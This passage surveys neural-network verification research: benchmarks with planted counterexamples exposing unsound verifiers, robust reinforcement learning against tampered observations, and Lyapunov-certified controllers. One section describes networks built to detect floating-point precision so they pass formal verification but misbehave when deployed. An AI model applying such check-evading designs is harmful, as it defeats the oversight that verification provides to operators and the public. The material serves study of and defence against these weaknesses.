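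The vision-transformer benchmark is more troubling. Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Zhang's team had filtered out most of the problems for which an attack could find a counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems and received the full 100 points, compared with 61.5 for α,β-CROWN. A program that answered "verified" every time would have scored as well as ACT. ACT may have made a real advance, but the organisers penalised it ten times on other benchmarks.

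In 2023 the team behind another verifier, Marabou, reported success on every problem in the same benchmark, but the result later turned out to be unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues, including Zhang and Hsieh, recount this episode in *SoundnessBench* (2024) to explain why they built a benchmark with known counterexamples.

The difficulty is planting a counterexample that a verifier's preliminary attack won't find. For each chosen input, the researchers picked a point close to the edge of the perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it by a very small margin. At the same time, they attacked the network and trained it to classify the resulting inputs correctly. Each round of training covered up to 300 recent attack results per input, because otherwise fixing one weakness tended to reopen another. They then discarded any counterexample that much stronger attacks could find. This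 left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, which they mixed with ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false.

α,β-CROWN failed the test. In one of its two modes, it reported proofs for all ten of the false properties on two networks that used average pooling, a step that replaces each patch of values with its mean. The cause was in auto_LiRPA. The library assumed that the pooling window always moved by its own width, and when that was not so it produced wrong bounds without any warning. NeuralSAT used the same library and made the same kind of error. The competition would have had trouble catching this, since agreement between two tools is weak evidence when they share the code that computes their bounds. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou also reported false proofs, on a network with tanh activations and on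 vision transformers, and Zhou and colleagues could not establish the exact cause.

Zhang's team proposed a version of SoundnessBench for the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN gave its only incorrect answer on that benchmark. The published count doesn't distinguish a false proof from an invalid counterexample. The penalty reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark to 83, while Vibecheck scored the full 100. The team deserves credit for proposing a test on which its own tool could lose points, but planted counterexamples can only expose bugs that affect the networks someone has built, so they can't show that a verifier is free of bugs.

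### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A correct proof may not apply to the network that a company runs. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store numbers to limited precision. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that even 0.1 has no exact binary form. A verifier can allow for rounding in its own calculations, but the deployed network also rounds, and not always in the same way.

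The order of operations can change the result of a floating-point calculation. In double precision, a computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If it rounds down to 2⁵³ and works from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different hardware and software may add the same numbers in different orders, and the order can even vary between runs on one machine.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* how an attacker could exploit this. They built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can be safe as a real-number function and pass verification, but misclassify most inputs on the machine that runs it. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Higher precision would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different function from the deployed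 one.

These networks were designed to be malicious. In an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly when the verified bound is close to zero, so a comfortable margin gives some protection. But the problem can also arise without sabotage. Szász and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the operations alone created adversarial inputs. One alternative is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems in C for this purpose, but its largest networks have about 170,000 parameters.

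The competition's organisers had the same difficulty with counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted inputs that broke a specification only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers cannot use the result to penalise another tool's proof.

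In the longer term, they aim to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check. For branch and bound, the proof could list the cases and the αs and βs used in each. Any permitted values give a valid bound, so the checker could recompute the bounds without searching for good values again. It would then confirm that the cases cover every allowed input. The checker could be much simpler than the verifier and share none of its code, which would have exposed the pooling error. The proof would still apply to the real-number network unless the checker also modelled the deployed machine's arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues argue is significantly harder to compute.

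## Robust reinforcement learning and verified controllers

Unlike an image classifier's errors, a robot's can build on one another, because each action affects the situation in which it must choose the next. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), joint first authors Zhang and Hongge Chen and their colleagues studied what happens when someone tampers with the agent's observations.

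Their first illustration is a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is slightly wrong, a route that is safe from the reported position may take the car into a wall.

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of reaching each next state from the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there. Zhang and Chen's team added an adversary to get the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. When the true state is s, the adversary gives the agent a false reading ν(s) from a perturbation set B(s), such as any position within the margin of error of the car's GPS. The agent chooses its action from the false reading, but the next state still depends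 on the true state s.

### An optimal policy that earns nothing

A three-state example in the 2020 paper shows how much false readings can reduce an agent's reward. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The best ordinary policy achieves this from any starting state by moving out of state 1 and staying in the other two.

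Suppose the adversary can report any state. In state 1 it reports state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3 it reports state 1, so the agent moves and earns nothing. The policy's value falls from 100 to 0 in every state. An agent that chooses its action by coin flip at every step ignores the reported state, so the adversary cannot affect it. It earns the reward half the time, and its value is 50.

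The coin-flipper isn't the best policy either. An agent that always stays gets 100 from states 2 and 3, but nothing from state 1. No policy can do at least as well as both agents from every state. To earn anything from state 1, an agent must have some chance of moving whatever it observes, because otherwise the adversary could keep sending a reading that makes it stay. But to earn 100 from state 2, it must never move.

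This argument applies to stationary policies, which choose actions by a fixed rule based only on the current reading. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a stationary policy that is best from every state, but an SA-MDP may have none. A designer then has to decide which starting states matter most, or give the agent a memory of earlier readings.

### From a bound to a training penalty

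The coin-flipper was safe because its behaviour did not depend on the reading. Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper extends this to policies whose behaviour depends on it only slightly. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. Let D be the largest such distance between the agent's action distribution at a true state and at any false reading allowed there. The theorem states that no adversary can lower the value of any state by more than C × D, where

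C = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

and max|R| is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty.

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, C is 19,802. Values then lie between −100 and 100, so the loss cannot exceed 200 whatever D is. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.0101, meaning a false reading can change the probability of any action by at most about one percentage point.

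Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) point out in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the constant is also slightly wrong, because the original proof left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one of its two terms. The corrected constant is 2·max|R|/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 in this example, so the correction makes little practical difference here.

A later paper, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025), still builds on the theorem. It bounds D using the sizes of the network's weights, then proves that deleting weights can never make this bound worse. The title overstates this result, because a bound can improve while the agent itself becomes easier to attack. This is a particular concern if the bound is loose, and Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can be.

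The theorem is more useful as a reason to train agents whose actions change little when their readings do. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for such changes to three standard learning algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) draws each action from a bell curve, and the network computes the curve's centre. The penalty is the square of the furthest distance that a false reading can move the centre, relative to the curve's width.
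- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) always chooses the same action for the same reading. Two different actions would have a total variation distance of 1 however close they were, so the team considered a version of the policy with a little random noise added. For small gaps, the distance is then roughly proportional to the gap between the two actions, and that gap is what they penalized.
- A deep Q-network (DQN) scores each action on a fixed list and takes the one with the highest score. The penalty discourages any false reading from letting another action overtake the original choice, or come within a set margin of it.

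Computing the penalty requires finding the worst false reading for each state. Ordinary gradient search gets stuck if it starts from the true reading, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. The team tried two other methods. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) adds random noise to the gradient search, but it may miss the worst reading. auto_LiRPA computes an upper bound on the penalty, which always covers the worst reading but may overestimate the harm.

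### Rewards under attack and certified actions

The team tested the PPO version, SA-PPO, on walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They tried five attacks on each agent, including new ones they had developed. The table gives average rewards, and the SA-PPO agents in it were trained with SGLD.

| Task | PPO, no attack | PPO, strongest attack | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, strongest attack |
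|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

On Humanoid, SA-PPO kept 92% of its reward under attack, while PPO kept 17%. The version trained with auto_LiRPA's bounds was less robust, with a reward of 4,690 under attack, but still far ahead of PPO. Training PPO on attacked readings did not work. When the researchers attacked half the training steps, the Humanoid agent earned a reward of only 234 even without an attack.

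These figures show how well the agents withstood five attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. The team did prove some individual actions robust, mainly in Atari video games, where the adversary could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. In Pong, the attack reduced a plain DQN from the best possible score, 21, to the worst, −21. Two versions of SA-DQN kept the full 21. The researchers could certify none of the actions of the version trained against PGD attacks, but they certified every action in 50 games for the version trained with certified bounds. No allowed change to the pixels could have altered any move in those games, so the scores are guaranteed too. In another game, RoadRunner, the attack did not lower the score of the version trained with certified bounds, but the team could certify only 47.5% of its actions.

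A walking robot is harder to certify because its actions are continuous. A false sensor reading usually changes the action a little, which changes the robot's next position, and the differences can grow over hundreds of steps. A verifier can bound the change in each action, but that doesn't bound the total reward. Zhang and colleagues considered a "certified reward" impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the environments are too complex.

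### Learned adversaries

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stronger attack by training the adversary with reinforcement learning as well. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the false readings and its reward is the negative of the agent's. An optimal adversary therefore exists, even when an optimal agent does not, and standard algorithms can search for it. They only need to run the agent and don't need access to its network's weights or gradients.

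A strong earlier attack had left two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, almost stationary, with less than a tenth of their normal reward. The learned adversary made them run in the wrong direction and collect large negative rewards. It also lowered the rewards of SA-PPO agents, so those agents were less robust than the 2020 tests had suggested.

Part of the vulnerability comes from the policy itself, not the network that implements it. The 2021 paper demonstrates this with an agent that uses a lookup table instead of a network to cross a grid containing traps. An adversary that can shift the agent's reported position by only one square repeatedly makes it hit a trap. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better in clear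 weather, but the wide one may be better in fog. An agent has to weigh later consequences to recognize this, and penalizing changes to single actions does not teach it to do so.

Zhang and Chen's team therefore trained the agent and the adversary in turn, a method they called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). They also gave some agents a memory of past readings and actions, and found that this could make them more robust, as the three-state example suggests. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, ATLA needs twice as many simulated steps because the adversary must be trained too. Their own method avoids the extra steps by computing the adversary's choices from the agent's estimates of future reward.

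Andam and colleagues have since tested the 2020 penalty much more severely, attacking each agent with 2,328 adversaries, each trained or configured differently. On Walker2d, the score of an agent trained with the penalty fell from 6,129 to 401 under attack. The agent did much better when the training program automatically raised the penalty's weight whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeded a set tolerance. Its score then fell from 5,763 to 3,866. On Hopper, this adjustment didn't help: the agent scored 1,074 under attack, compared with 1,129 with a fixed weight. Each evaluation took about 1,400 CPU-hours, but an untested adversary might still lower the scores further.

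### Proving that a controller settles

Control theory offers a way to prove something about a robot's whole path without following it step by step. Suppose a controlled system moves from state x to state g(x) at each step, and should settle at a target x*. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, rather like an amount of energy, and must satisfy two conditions:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state.
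- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% at each step, so at most about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. If the conditions hold throughout a region that the system cannot leave, every path that starts there converges to the target, so the verifier only has to check a single step from each state.

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) checked these conditions with mixed-integer programming, which required approximating the system's motion by straight-line pieces. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) instead used α,β-CROWN and extended it to handle functions such as sine and cosine directly. Zhang was its senior author. The team trained the controller together with V and chose a formula for V that satisfies the first condition automatically,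 so the verifier had to check only the second.

α,β-CROWN proves statements of the form "F(x) > 0 for every x in a box". The region in which V has to fall is usually not a box, since it consists of the states in a box B where V(x) is below some threshold ρ. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, including places from which the system might escape. Yang and colleagues instead ask the verifier to prove that every x in B satisfies at least one of these:

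- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the region and needs no guarantee.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is still in B.

An either-or condition holds when the larger of two numbers is positive. For the fall in V, the verifier can therefore use

F(x) = max{V(x) − ρ, (1 − κ)V(x) − V(g(x))}

and it checks in a similar way that g(x) stays within each side of the box. At the target itself F is exactly zero, so Li and colleagues allow a tiny tolerance in their tutorial. The controller, the equations of motion and V all form part of F, and α,β-CROWN bounds them together. Because the state has few dimensions, it splits the box instead of splitting on neurons.

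The new formulation can also certify a larger region. In an example from the 2024 paper, the state is a point in the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, and every step moves it a tenth of the way to the centre. V is the squared distance from the centre. Every path from the square converges, and the new condition certifies the whole square, whereas earlier methods could certify only the largest disc inside it, which covers 79% of the area.

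The hardest system in the paper was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, report that verifying it took 1.1 hours when the controller received the exact state. It took 8.9 hours when a second network had to estimate the state from sensor measurements, because the proof also had to cover errors in the estimate. Shi and colleagues, again including Zhang, reduced these times to 49 seconds and 0.8 hours. During training, they computed the same kind of bounds that the verifier uses, optimized the networks to tighten those bounds, and split up the parts of the box where the proof was failing.

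Their certified regions were also 16 and 164 times larger by volume. The regions are only modestly wider, because volume grows quickly with width when there are many dimensions. The quadrotor has six state variables when its exact state is known, so a region with 16 times the volume is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction.

All these guarantees apply to the modelled system. Shi and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known, and Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the starting state but not for noisy sensors. In the competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark, a trained network simulates the quadrotor, so a proof applies to that network's predictions.

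A proof can allow for some error if the model includes it. Li and colleagues describe a version of the Lyapunov condition in which a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, can raise V by at most v at each step. At the edge of the region, where V = ρ, the controller lowers V by at least κρ. If v is no more than κρ, the system stays inside the region, although it may never settle exactly at the target. Someone still has to justify v for the real machine. A false sensor reading could in principle be treated as one of these disturbances, which would bring the proof closer to Zhang's example of an aircraft that stays safe when its sensors are slightly wrong. The 2024 quadrotor proofs certify the path only under the assumption of accurate sensors, and his reinforcement learning work on false readings can't certify a walking robot's path.

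### What a specification can express

A common objection to this approach is that many safety goals cannot be written as specifications. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Developers of the rival verifiers Marabou and PyRAT helped write it, so the criticism comes from within the field. Some of the problems come from the file formats. VNN-LIB, the format the competition uses, could refer to only one network at a time, and a one-line definition of robustness took a couple of thousand lines for a small image. Better languages can fix this, and the paper describes two, CAISAR and Vehicle.

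A better specification language doesn't help when nobody can define the relevant inputs. A specification for a car's vision system should cover the images the car might encounter, but that set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers use small regions around images they already have. There is also no formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian", which a rule about braking for pedestrians would need.

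Some important goals can be written down, and control provides good examples. "The quadrotor returns to its target from any state in this region" is a precise claim about physical quantities. Safe regions can be specified too, as Li and colleagues show with barrier functions. A barrier function h is at least zero in the safe region and negative outside it. The verifier proves that h cannot decrease where it equals zero, so a system that starts in the safe region never leaves. ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, is an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks take five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft. Its designers wrote nine properties. One of them, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

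This reply is convincing where the state consists of a few measured quantities and engineers have a good model of how they change. It is much weaker for systems that depend on cameras. Yang and colleagues' method can handle a controller that receives only sensor measurements, but it requires a known function that gives the measurement for each state. Such a function is easy to write for a height sensor, but for a camera on a busy street it would have to predict the image from every possible arrangement of vehicles, people and light.
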